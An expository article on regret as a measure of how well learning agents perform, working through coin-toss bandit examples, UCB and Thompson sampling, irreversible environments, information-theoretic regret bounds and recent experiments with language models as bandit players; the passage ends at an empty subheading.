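# Regret as a test of learning agents, and its limits when the learning target keeps changing

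## What is regret, and what does the comparison agent know?

Regret measures what a decision-maker loses by not knowing something. It is the expected reward of an imagined second decision-maker, who has the missing knowledge from the start, minus the expected reward of the first. Statisticians were using regret by the early 1950s, and game theorists adopted it soon afterwards. It is now a standard measure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with programs that learn by acting and observing the results.

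The vocabulary here follows *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023). The learner is an *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step the agent takes an *action* and the environment returns an *observation*. The *history* is all the actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that takes any history and gives the probability of each possible next action. A program that revises its estimates after every observation still follows one policy, because the revising is part of the rule. The *reward* is a number computed at each step from the history, the action and the observation, using a formula the designer picks to express what the agent is for. For example, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a text-message assistant as an agent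 whose actions are the messages it sends and whose observations are the replies.

Suppose an agent has two coins and must toss one of them at every step. Heads earns one point and tails earns nothing. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know these numbers or which coin is better. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) posed this problem for two coins of unknown bias, with a dollar for each head, and treated it as a simplified picture of how anyone learns from past experience. The agent is scored only on its tosses and never has to say which coin is better, so every toss it uses to learn about a coin also counts toward its score.

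Suppose the agent has 700 points after 1,000 tosses. We can conclude almost nothing from that total alone. Someone who knew the two biases would toss coin A every time and expect 800 points, while someone who picked a coin at random each time would expect 650, so the agent's score is a third of the way from the random player's expected score to the informed player's. If the biases had been 0.7 and 0.2, even someone who knew them could expect no more than 700. If they had been 0.95 and 0.65, picking at random would have earned about 800, and an agent with 700 would have done worse than that. Rewards in other settings are even harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues discuss a program that forecasts electricity prices, with the negative squared error as its reward, and nobody can judge whether a total of minus 300 is good without knowing how predictable prices are.

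### Reward minus a benchmark

Regret compares an agent's earnings with those of the informed agent. The informed agent earns an average of 0.8 points a step and the random one 0.65, so the random agent has a regret of 0.15 a step, which continues indefinitely because the agent never changes how it chooses. Robbins described the same difference as the loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", and also analysed a slightly better rule, which keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. With biases of 0.8 and 0.5, this rule stays with coin A for an average of five tosses at a time and with coin B for two. It therefore earns 5/7 of a point a step, about 0.714, and its regret is about 0.086. This improves on random choice, but the rule looks back only one toss, so it keeps returning to coin B however much experience it has, and its regret also continues indefinitely.

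In the general definition, Kumar and colleagues separate two things that the coin example runs together. The *learning target*, written $\chi$, is the unknown quantity that one takes the agent to be learning about. Here it is the pair of biases. The *target policy*, written $\tilde\pi_\chi$, is the way of acting that the agent would follow if it knew $\chi$: here, toss the coin with the higher bias. An imaginary agent that follows the target policy is the *comparator*, and its total reward is the *benchmark*. Write $\bar r_{\chi,\tilde\pi,T}$ for the comparator's expected reward per step over $T$ steps, given $\chi$, and $\bar r_{\pi,T}$ for that of the real agent with policy $\pi$. The average regret over $T$ steps is then

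$$\overline{\text{Regret}}_{\chi,\tilde\pi}(T\mid\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\bar r_{\chi,\tilde\pi,T}-\bar r_{\pi,T}\right].$$

These are expected rewards, and actual rewards can differ noticeably from them in small samples. Over 1,000 tosses, even the informed agent's actual score will typically differ from 800 by about a dozen points, and regret does not include this random variation.

The comparator has *privileged knowledge* because it starts with $\chi$, which the real agent can only infer from its history. In the coin example, it knows the biases but not how the next toss will land. Nobody proposes to build such an agent. Kumar and colleagues treat the learning target and the target policy as devices that the analyst chooses for interpreting performance, and the same agent in the same environment will have a different regret under a different choice.

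An agent has *vanishing regret* if its regret per step falls to zero or below over time. (Formally, the limit superior of the average regret, the highest level to which it keeps returning, is at most zero.) Regret can be negative because the definition does not require the target policy to be a good one. For example, the random agent has a regret of minus 0.15 against a comparator that always tosses coin B. Regret is *persistent* if it instead stays above some positive level forever, as it does for the random agent and the switch-on-tails rule when the comparator tosses coin A.

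### Totals and rates

Many papers report *cumulative* regret, the total shortfall over all $T$ steps, which is the regret per step multiplied by $T$. They call an agent successful if its cumulative regret is "sublinear", meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$. This is the same condition as vanishing regret, because the total grows more slowly than $T$ exactly when the total divided by $T$ goes to zero. The random agent's cumulative regret is $0.15\,T$, so it grows linearly, reaching 150 points after 1,000 steps and 150,000 after a million.

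Total regret can grow without limit and still be sublinear, as it does under a rule from Robbins. The experimenter fixes in advance two sparse lists of steps, one reserved for each coin, and on every other step tosses whichever coin has the better average so far. The lists must never end, but they must take up a smaller and smaller share of the steps. For example, coin A could be assigned the perfect squares (steps 1, 4, 9 and so on) and coin B the numbers just after them. Over a million steps, this schedule forces about 1,000 tosses of the worse coin. Each forced toss loses 0.3 points on average, so together they lose about 300 points, or 0.0003 a step. Mistakes on the free steps become rare fast enough that they add only a constant. Robbins proved that the loss per toss goes to zero for every pair of coins, and for any two sources of reward that have a mean.

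Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, established how slowly total regret can grow. Their paper still puts "regret" in quotation marks, but defines it in the modern way, as $n$ times the best mean reward minus the expected total reward after $n$ trials. They studied the multi-armed bandit, an imagined slot machine with several arms that pay out at different unknown rates. *Bandit* now refers to any repeated choice in which one sees only the reward of the action taken. In such a problem, regret is the sum over the inferior arms of the gap in mean reward times the expected number of pulls. Lai and Robbins considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$ for every possible set of arms, and proved that the regret of any such rule must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. The constant of proportionality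 depends on how hard it is to tell the arms apart statistically. For coins of 0.8 and 0.5, it is about 1.34, which gives a regret of roughly 19 points over a million tosses, compared with 300 for the schedule of squares.

The logarithm never stops growing because a run of bad luck can make a good coin look poor, so an agent that must do well with any set of coins has to keep retesting the ones that look worse, though less and less often. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that attain the bound. Under these rules, the agent tosses the coin that looks best unless an optimistic estimate for another coin, which allows for how little the agent has tossed it, reaches the first coin's average. Even the best possible learner of this kind therefore has a cumulative regret that grows forever, while its regret per step approaches zero.

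### Averages, worst cases and hindsight

The coins are a *stationary* environment, meaning that the chances behind events do not change. Coin A lands heads with chance 0.8 on the first toss and on the millionth. Results still vary from toss to toss, and the agent's beliefs still change. Someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and then sees three heads in four tosses, should raise the chance they give to heads on the next toss from one half to two thirds, although the coin has not changed. Kumar and colleagues express the idea as a fixed latent variable, a hidden quantity that never changes.

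Even in a stationary world, an agent's regret depends on which coins it happens to face. The expectation in the formula above accounts for this by also averaging over the learning target, weighted by a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible environments. Lu and colleagues treat the prior as representing the designer's own uncertainty. The result is *Bayesian regret*. Suppose the designer knows that one coin has bias 0.8 and the other 0.5, and thinks each is equally likely to be the left-hand coin. An agent that always tosses the left-hand coin has a regret of zero if that coin is the good one and 0.3 if it isn't, which averages to 0.15, the same as for the agent that chooses at random. If the designer is instead 90% sure that the left-hand coin is the good one, the first agent's Bayesian regret drops to 0.03 even though it has learned nothing, so the figure is only as reliable as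 the prior.

*Worst-case regret* is the agent's regret in the least favourable environment of some agreed class, so it requires no prior. By this measure, the stubborn agent scores 0.3 and the random one 0.15. Robbins calculated worst-case regret over all possible pairs of coins and found that choosing at random can cost up to 50 cents a toss, while the rule that switches after tails costs at most about 17 cents. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a Bayesian agent can exploit what its designer already knows, while a policy designed to keep worst-case regret small needs no prior and copes better with surprises.

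Under a given prior the benchmark is the same for every agent, so ranking agents by Bayesian regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward. Subtracting the benchmark only sets the zero point. When agents are ranked by their worst case, the subtraction can change the order, which is why the statistician Leonard Savage insisted on it. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) imagines a person with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it is not. A free test of the ladder is right 99 times in 100. Someone who looks only at the worst possible expected income will throw the ladder away whatever the test shows, because that guarantees minus 1, while trusting the test gives an expected income of minus 1.09 if the ladder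 is defective. No imperfect test could change this person's mind. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, while following the test has an expected regret of at most 0.09, so the test result can affect the choice of someone who judges by worst-case regret.

Savage called the quantity "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that people find out how much they missed. That suggestion would be wrong for the agent with the coins, which could not compute its own regret because it doesn't know the coins' biases. Savage reports that the statistician Abraham Wald credited him with the idea, but Savage gives Wald most of the credit.

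*Static regret* compares the agent's total reward with that of the best single action in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most if the agent had played it throughout the events that actually occurred. This requires no prior and no fixed probabilities, and a hostile opponent may choose the events. The idea goes back to a 1957 paper on repeated games by James Hannan, who had begun research under Robbins. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) explains that Hannan's player uses a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves. Without the smoothing, an opponent who could predict the reply could exploit it. *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, by Hannan's student Gilliland, shows that the average regret shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. Few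 people noticed until computer scientists rediscovered the result in the 1990s. Game theorists now call a strategy "Hannan consistent" if its static regret vanishes. Hannan's player sees every move of the opponent, but comparable guarantees exist for bandits. Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* surveys randomized rules whose regret bounds hold for any assignment of rewards to the arms.

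A comparator chosen in hindsight benefits from luck as well as knowledge. Suppose two fair coins are each tossed 1,000 times. Knowing the biases doesn't help, since either coin earns 500 points on average, but the coin that happened to do better will have about 509. Even an agent that plays as well as possible therefore has a static regret of about nine points. This excess per step shrinks as the run gets longer, and if the coins' biases are fixed, the best action in hindsight eventually becomes the one an informed agent would have chosen.

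When the chances change over time, an agent can have low static regret and still perform badly. If coin A lands heads on odd steps and tails on even ones, and coin B does the reverse, always choosing the same coin earns an average of half a point per step. Choosing at random earns the same on average, so its average static regret is zero. An agent that noticed the pattern would earn a full point every step, giving it a static regret of minus 0.5 per step. Random choice counts as a failure here only if the comparator can switch coins too. It can in *dynamic regret*, where, as Murphy defines it, the comparator follows the best policy at each moment.

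## What does it prove when an agent's regret vanishes?

Some rules, such as Robbins's schedule of forced tosses, have vanishing regret for any two coins with fixed biases. So if an agent's regret persists on such coins, the agent is at fault. This makes vanishing regret a useful sanity check, because a defect in learning can be hard to detect otherwise.

An agent that tosses each coin once and then always tosses the one with the better average so far is following a *greedy* rule. This usually works, but the agent can get stuck on the worse coin. There is a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 probability that coin A, with its bias of 0.8, lands tails on its first toss and coin B, with its bias of 0.5, lands heads. Coin A's average is then 0, while coin B's drifts down towards 0.5 but can never reach 0 because of that first head. The agent therefore tosses coin B forever and loses 0.3 points a step on average.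 Averaged over all possible runs, this case alone gives a regret of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 a step. The total is higher because the agent can get stuck in other ways. For example, if both coins start with tails and the agent breaks ties at random, there is about a 38% chance that coin B lands heads before coin A does, and the agent then stays with coin B.

Someone who watched a single run would probably notice nothing wrong, since in most runs the agent settles on coin A and then plays exactly as the informed agent would. In the bad runs, its estimate for coin B rests on thousands of tosses and its estimate for coin A on only one, and it never corrects the imbalance. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, likewise construct a fixed environment in which choosing by average reward makes cumulative regret grow linearly.

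A common remedy is to choose a coin at random on a fixed share of the steps, say one in ten, and to be greedy on the rest. Unlike the greedy agent, which explores too little, this one can't get stuck, but it never stops exploring. However much evidence it has, it tosses the worse coin on one step in twenty, which loses 0.015 points a step on average. Its regret is therefore linear, like the greedy agent's, so it also fails the check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note this linear regret in *When Greedy Wins*, where they use the rule as a baseline.

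### Upper-confidence rules and Thompson sampling

An *upper-confidence* rule adds a bonus to the average of any coin that the agent has seldom tried. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002 and which follows the same idea as the optimistic estimates of Lai and Robbins. The agent first tosses each coin once. After $t$ tosses in all, it gives each coin $i$ the score

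$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the coin's average so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tossed it, and $c$ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. It then tosses the coin with the highest score.

With $c = 1$, the agent goes back to coin A after the start that trapped the greedy agent. After one toss of coin A (tails) and four of coin B (two heads), coin A scores 0 + 1.27 and coin B scores only 0.5 + 0.63. Because $\log t$ keeps growing, a neglected coin's bonus rises until the agent tries it again. In the long run, the agent tosses coin B only while coin B's bonus exceeds the 0.3 gap between the coins, which keeps $n_B$ to about $\log t/0.09$. Over a million tosses, the agent tosses coin B about 150 times and has a regret of about 46 points. The minimum from Lai and Robbins's bound is roughly 19 points.

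*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses randomness instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each coin's bias. At every step it draws one value at random from each distribution, tosses the coin with the higher draw, and updates that coin's distribution. If the agent initially treats every bias as equally likely, each distribution can be described, as Kumar and colleagues do, by a beta distribution with two parameters that both start at 1. A head adds one to the first parameter and a tail adds one to the second. After the unlucky start, the draw for coin A still has a one in six chance of beating the draw for coin B, so the agent will soon try coin A again. As tosses accumulate, the distributions narrow and the worse coin rarely gets the higher draw. At each step, the agent picks a coin with the same probability that it currently gives to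 that coin being the better one. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in 2012 that for coins like these, the regret of Thompson sampling grows as slowly as Lai and Robbins's bound allows.

The logarithmic rate applies to a fixed pair of coins as the run gets longer. Its multiplier is roughly one over the gap between the biases, so it becomes very large for coins that are nearly alike. But when the coins are nearly alike, each toss of the worse one also loses little, so regret over a run of fixed length is greatest at an intermediate gap. Telling apart two coins whose biases differ by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tosses. If the gap is 0.01, that is about 10,000 tosses, and an agent that has only 10,000 will use a good share of them on the worse coin, losing an average of 0.01 each time. In general, the hardest gap for a run of $T$ tosses is about $1/\sqrt T$, and the regret at that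 gap grows like $\sqrt T$. With $K$ arms, worst-case regret is at least proportional to $\sqrt{KT}$ for any agent, and UCB1 comes within a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ of this bound.

Regret can vanish faster when the agent doesn't have to explore. Kumar and colleagues consider an agent that predicts what it will see next and earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This agent doesn't have to explore because it sees the outcome whatever it predicts, whereas an agent choosing between two coins learns only about the one it chooses. The best possible predictor's regret per step is at most the entropy of the learning target divided by $T$. Entropy measures how much information it takes to identify the target. If the target is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, its entropy is about 6.9, so the predictor's total regret never exceeds about 6.9, however long it runs.

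### What a passing agent can still get wrong

Whether regret vanishes depends only on its average per step in the limit, so no finite stretch of play affects it. An agent that tosses coin B for 10,000 steps and then plays perfectly has lost 3,000 points. Its average regret is 0.3 per step after the first 10,000 steps, 0.003 after a million, and zero in the limit, so the agent passes the test.

The delay can be far longer than that. Suppose heads earns 100 points instead of 1, but UCB1 keeps its usual bonus, which is designed for rewards between 0 and 1. If coin A's first flip is tails and coin B's is heads, coin B's average soon settles near 50, while coin A's score is only $\sqrt{\log t}$. The agent will almost certainly not try coin A again until about step $e^{2500}$, a number with more than a thousand digits. Its regret still vanishes in the limit, but in any feasible run it behaves like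 the greedy agent. A theorem is therefore much more useful if it bounds regret at a stated number of steps.

In an experiment, an agent that has lost 0.3 points a step for 1,000 steps may be stuck forever or about to improve, and its regret so far is the same either way. To tell which, one has to look at how the agent chooses, and in particular at whether it will ever retry an option it has dropped.

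A weak comparator also makes the test easy to pass. The random agent passes, for example, when the comparator always tosses coin B. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of an "uninformative" learning target, where the comparator has no information that the agent lacks. The best possible agent then has zero regret from the first step, before it has learned anything.

Finally, each guarantee covers only the environments its proof assumes. UCB1's guarantee holds only for coins whose chances stay the same, and Thompson sampling can do badly when those chances change quickly. Both rules also rely on the agent being able to return to a coin it has neglected.

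### Irreversible choices

Suppose an agent's first action takes it through one of two doors. Behind one, every step earns 1 point forever, and behind the other, every step earns nothing and there is no way back. The agent thinks each door is equally likely to be the good one, while the comparator always takes the good one. Whatever the agent does, it has an even chance of choosing the wrong door, so its expected reward and expected regret are both 1/2 a step forever. Even without the prior, however the agent chooses, its expected regret is at least 1/2 a step in at least one of the two possible worlds. Persistent regret here isn't evidence of a defect in the agent, because the only way to find out about a door is to go through it.

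Most theorems about regret exclude such worlds by assumption. Many of these theorems concern *Markov decision processes*, in which the chances of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A process is *communicating* if the agent can get from any state to any other. Its *diameter*, $D$, is the expected length of the fastest route between the two states that are hardest to connect. The world with the two doors is not communicating, so its diameter is infinite.

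Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published the standard result for communicating processes in 2010. Their algorithm, UCRL2, extends the upper-confidence idea from coins to whole processes. The agent counts what has followed each action in each state and considers every process statistically compatible with those counts. It picks the one that would allow the highest reward and follows the best policy for it. It replans whenever its count for some action in some state has doubled. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, its regret over $T$ steps is at most about $DS\sqrt{AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in the worst case. The diameter $D$ appears because the agent loses roughly the time it needs to get back after a wrong turn. If there is no way back, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

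*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Jan Leike and co-authors, drops states and lets the environment depend on the entire history. The agent now draws a whole environment from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. This method, Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret if the environment is *recoverable* and the discounting meets a certain condition. Recoverable means that, whatever the agent has done, the value it can still attain approaches the value it could have attained after playing optimally from the start. Value here is discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less.

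According to the paper, without recoverability, regret may grow linearly even for an agent that knows the environment and maximises its discounted reward. Suppose reward at each step counts half as much as at the step before, and the agent must choose between two options. The first gives 1 point now and 0.1 a step forever after, while the second gives nothing now and 1 point a step forever after. The agent values the first at 1.1 and the second at 1, so it takes the first. Its regret then grows by 0.9 a step, even though it already knew the environment.

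Recoverability is a strong assumption for a robot that can break or a trader who can go bankrupt. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour. They instead let the agent ask a mentor. At the two doors, one question to someone who knows the answer is enough, but asking rarely over a long life is harder. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had left open whether an agent with only one attempt at an irreversible process could keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that does this even with infinitely many states. The agent has to apply what it learns to similar states, since otherwise it would need to ask again at every new one. The guarantee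 depends on having a good mentor, who supplies knowledge that the agent couldn't safely acquire on its own.

### Language models as bandit players

Researchers have begun to give bandit problems to large language models, which in these experiments learn only from the record of past choices and rewards in their prompt. Theory is little help with such agents, because few papers seek strong regret guarantees for them. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that only a small number of the papers combining the two do so. The evidence therefore comes from short runs, which can't show what happens in the limit, so researchers also look for signs that an agent has stopped trying the best arm.

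In an early study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tried 32 prompt designs. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that only one of them explored reliably, and it had GPT-4 reason step by step from a ready-made summary of the results. Gurjar and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, over 500 choices. Each wrong choice lost the agent 0.2 points, so an agent could lose at most 100. They ran the language model 20 times at each setting and the classical rules 1,000 times.

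| Agent | Regret after 500 steps | Runs with no choice of the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |

At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer. It stopped choosing the best arm in nine out of ten runs and did much worse than the greedy rule. A higher temperature makes the output more random. This prevented the model from dropping the best arm altogether, but it also produced more invalid answers and kept the model from settling consistently on that arm.

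Choi and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two helpers, one who was right 60% of the time and one who was right 50% of the time. The prompt listed each helper's record and advised the model that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. Over 30 runs, the models mostly sent nearly all their questions to one helper, often the worse one, while UCB1 favoured the better one. Fifty questions are too few to tell 60% from 50% reliably, so settling on the wrong helper is weak evidence of a defect. When one helper was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, Qwen still frequently sent nearly every question to the worse one, which is stronger evidence.

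Choi and colleagues ran another test, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, to find out why Qwen failed. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen ended up favouring the worse helper in half the runs and had a regret of 20.0. With the UCB formula in the prompt, it favoured the worse helper in 23.3% of runs and its regret fell to 13.5. When a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to choose, it never ended up favouring the worse helper, and its regret was 9.9, almost the same as UCB1's 9.8. So Qwen could act on the scores but couldn't reliably compute them.

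Low regret doesn't always come from learning. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms with noiseless rewards, so one try of each arm was enough to identify the best. They scaled regret so that 0 meant always choosing the best arm and 1 always choosing the worst. UCB1 scored 0.15. Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16 when the arms had random codes as names, and between 0.00 and 0.03 when they were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" to match their rewards. With the top and bottom names swapped, Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo-3.1-32B reached 1.00 in one scenario. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly stayed close to UCB1, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes with misleading descriptions. There were only ten runs per condition, but the effects are large. Someone who had tested Qwen only with helpful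 names would have mistaken its reliance on their meaning for learning.

Training can lower regret and still leave the greedy agent's defect in place. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on bandit problems and compared them with UCB over 64 runs of 300 steps. In one version, the model earned a reward in training whenever its choice matched UCB's. It ended up with a slightly higher average reward than UCB, 1.05 against 1.04, and chose the best of five arms more often. Yet it abandoned the best arm for the whole second half in 9.4% of runs, compared with 4.7% for UCB and none for the untrained model. That is six runs against three, which would be thin evidence on its own. But the model's written reasoning shows where the problem comes from. In 98% of cases it used a formula that resembles UCB's but has $\log(n_i+1)$ in place of $\log t$. The bonus of a neglected arm then stays fixed instead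 of growing, so nothing brings the agent back. An agent that followed this formula exactly would have persistent regret, even though it beats UCB over 300 steps. (The trained model made enough arithmetic errors that it didn't follow it exactly.)

Regret also doesn't distinguish between different causes of a shortfall. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave models a fixed allowance of text for each of 100 choices among 25 arms, and an agent that used it up before choosing earned nothing. When Qwen3-14B could also observe other agents' choices, it chose an arm in only 81% of rounds, down from 98% on its own. The rewards it missed in the other rounds were not caused by a wrong estimate of any arm.

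*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) separates two of these reasons and tests newer models. An agent gets 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates. Only its final pick counts, so the score is not a cumulative regret. The paper splits the shortfall into *exploration loss*, from never measuring a better candidate, and *selection loss*, from picking the wrong one among those measured. On an artificial landscape where the best candidate was worth 8.76, a simple scripted rule picked candidates worth 7.87 on average. All five models did worse, averaging between 7.62 and 7.76. Opus 4.7 and two others spent at least three quarters of their measurements on candidates they had already tested, and most of their shortfall was exploration loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro retested only 14% of the time and had a larger selection loss than the script, because it often picked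 a candidate because of a single lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the script on one of two real protein datasets, though the margin was uncertain. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the record in each prompt, so the results may understate what a better-equipped agent could do. For the three that retested too much, a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, while a summary of their readings made almost no difference.

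## How much should the comparison agent be told?

An agent's regret depends on how much the analyst lets the comparator know. Suppose an agent has learned that coin A, with a bias of 0.8, is better than coin B, with a bias of 0.5, and now always tosses coin A. Against a comparator that knows both biases, the agent has no further regret. A comparator that could foresee how both coins were about to land would miss a point only when both were about to land tails, which happens one time in ten, so it would earn 0.9 points a step on average. The agent's regret against this comparator grows by an average of 0.1 a step forever, although there is nothing wrong with how the agent learns. A comparator that knows only which coin is better earns an average of 0.8 a step, the same as one that knows both biases exactly.

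Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for a useful learning target. An agent that knew the target should be able to work out its actions with little computation, the target policy should earn as much as the analyst wants, and the real agent should be able to learn enough in a reasonable time to do about as well. The rules of chess fail the first condition because, although they determine the best move in every position, nobody can compute that move from them. A comparator that always tosses coin B fails the second. Knowing every toss in advance fails the third, since no amount of experience would let an agent match it. The two biases and the identity of the better coin each meet all three conditions.

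### What a forecaster pays for information

The time needed to learn a target is easiest to calculate for an agent that only makes forecasts and is rewarded with the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. A forecast of 100% that comes true earns 0, and a forecast of 50% that comes true earns −0.69. This reward is the negative of the *log-loss* that engineers commonly use to train neural networks. The true probabilities have the highest expected reward, so an agent can't expect to gain by misreporting its beliefs.

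Let $P_t^\chi$ be the forecast of a comparator that knows both the target $\chi$ and the history, and let $P_t$ be the forecast of the agent, which knows only the history. The agent's expected regret at that step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P_t^\chi(O_{t+1})}{P_t(O_{t+1})}\right],$$

where $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. This is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative. The agent's best option is to average the forecasts it would make under each possible value of $\chi$, weighted by how probable the history makes that value. For an agent that does this, the expected regret equals the *mutual information* between $\chi$ and the next observation, which is the average amount by which the observation will reduce the agent's uncertainty about $\chi$.

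These reductions add up. Over $T$ steps they come to $\mathbb{I}(\chi;H_T)$, the information that the whole history $H_T$ carries about the target. The history can't contain more information about the target than it takes to identify the target, which is its entropy $\mathbb{H}(\chi)$. Therefore

$$\overline{\text{Regret}}(T)=\frac{\mathbb{I}(\chi;H_T)}{T}\le\frac{\mathbb{H}(\chi)}{T}.$$

In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) prove the equality and describe it by saying that an optimal algorithm "never makes the same mistake twice". The inequality gives the limit of 6.9 on a forecaster's total regret when the target has 1,000 equally likely values.

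Suppose an agent forecasts the tosses of a single coin whose bias is either 0.8 or 0.5, each equally likely. The entropy of the target is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. (A *nat* is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats.) The best first forecast is a 65% chance of heads. Its expected regret is about 0.051 nats, which is also how much information the first toss provides about the coin's bias. As evidence accumulates, the agent's forecasts approach the comparator's. Its total regret over all the tosses is at most 0.69 nats, so its average regret after 10,000 tosses is at most 0.00007 nats per toss.

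An agent whose forecasts are worse than the best available forecast has additional regret, equal to the average divergence between that forecast and its own. Regret therefore has two parts. The first comes from having to acquire information about the target, which every agent must do, and the second comes from using that information badly. If the target has finite entropy, the first part, averaged over steps, goes to zero, so any per-step regret that persists must come from the second. Vanishing regret therefore works as a check on a learner, but the check depends on the target.

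Without a prior, the best achievable worst-case regret has a similar formula, which replaces the mutual information with the *channel capacity*, the most information that the history could carry about the target under any prior. Jeon and Van Roy present this as a classical result. They prefer to average over a prior because worst-case bounds for complicated targets, such as the weights of a deep neural network, can be far too loose unless someone chooses the set of possible targets very carefully.

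### Targets that nobody can learn exactly

A coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1. Specifying it exactly takes infinitely many digits, so its entropy is infinite and the bound $\mathbb{H}(\chi)/T$ gives no limit. Information theory has a similar quantity for continuous variables, *differential entropy*, which replaces the sum over possible values with an integral. Jeon and Van Roy explain why it can't be used here. For a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, the differential entropy is −0.69, which can't be an upper limit on a regret that is never negative. Differential entropy also depends on the units. For an unknown length, it increases by ln 100 when one switches from metres to centimetres, although the uncertainty about the length is unchanged.

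The agent doesn't need all the digits, however. After 100 tosses it couldn't tell a bias of 0.8 from one of 0.8001, and forecasts based on either would earn practically the same. So suppose the comparator knows only a blurred version of the target, and the blur costs it at most $\varepsilon$ a step. Among all the blurred versions that are good enough, one can look for the version that contains the least information about the target. That amount is the *rate*, $\mathbb{H}_\varepsilon(\chi)$. The idea comes from data compression, where the same calculation gives the fewest bits that can store a picture at a given quality. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, used it to bound the regret of the best forecaster from both sides:

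$$\sup_{\varepsilon\ge0}\min\left(\frac{\mathbb{H}_\varepsilon(\chi)}{T},\varepsilon\right)\le\overline{\text{Regret}}(T)\le\inf_{\varepsilon\ge0}\left(\frac{\mathbb{H}_\varepsilon(\chi)}{T}+\varepsilon\right).$$

The upper bound holds because learning the blurred version adds at most $\mathbb{H}_\varepsilon(\chi)$ to the agent's total regret, and the blur adds at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The agent doesn't need to choose $\varepsilon$, so the analyst can pick the value that minimizes the sum. For the lower bound, take any $\varepsilon$. If the history contains less than $\mathbb{H}_\varepsilon(\chi)$ nats about the target, the agent can't yet make forecasts within $\varepsilon$ of the comparator's, so its regret is still growing by more than $\varepsilon$ per step. If the history contains at least that much, the agent's total regret is already at least $\mathbb{H}_\varepsilon(\chi)$.

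Jeon and Van Roy calculate the rate for linear regression, in which each output is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs plus random noise, and the target is the list of weights. When the noise and the weighted sum have equal variance, their result implies a regret per step of at most about $\frac{d}{2T}\left(1+\ln\frac{T}{d}\right)$. With 10 weights and 1,000 observations, this bound is 0.028. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 observations, it is 0.5, but an agent that ignored the data would have a regret per step of at most about 0.35. The third condition, that the target can be learned in reasonable time, therefore holds here only if the observations far outnumber the weights.

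Counting parameters can also make a target look harder than it is. Jeon and colleagues studied neural networks with weights drawn from a particular prior. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of observations needed grew in proportion to the network's depth and didn't depend on its width. Networks from this prior nearly always have a simple approximation that predicts almost as well, so their rate is low even when they have an enormous number of weights.

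### One forecaster, three comparators

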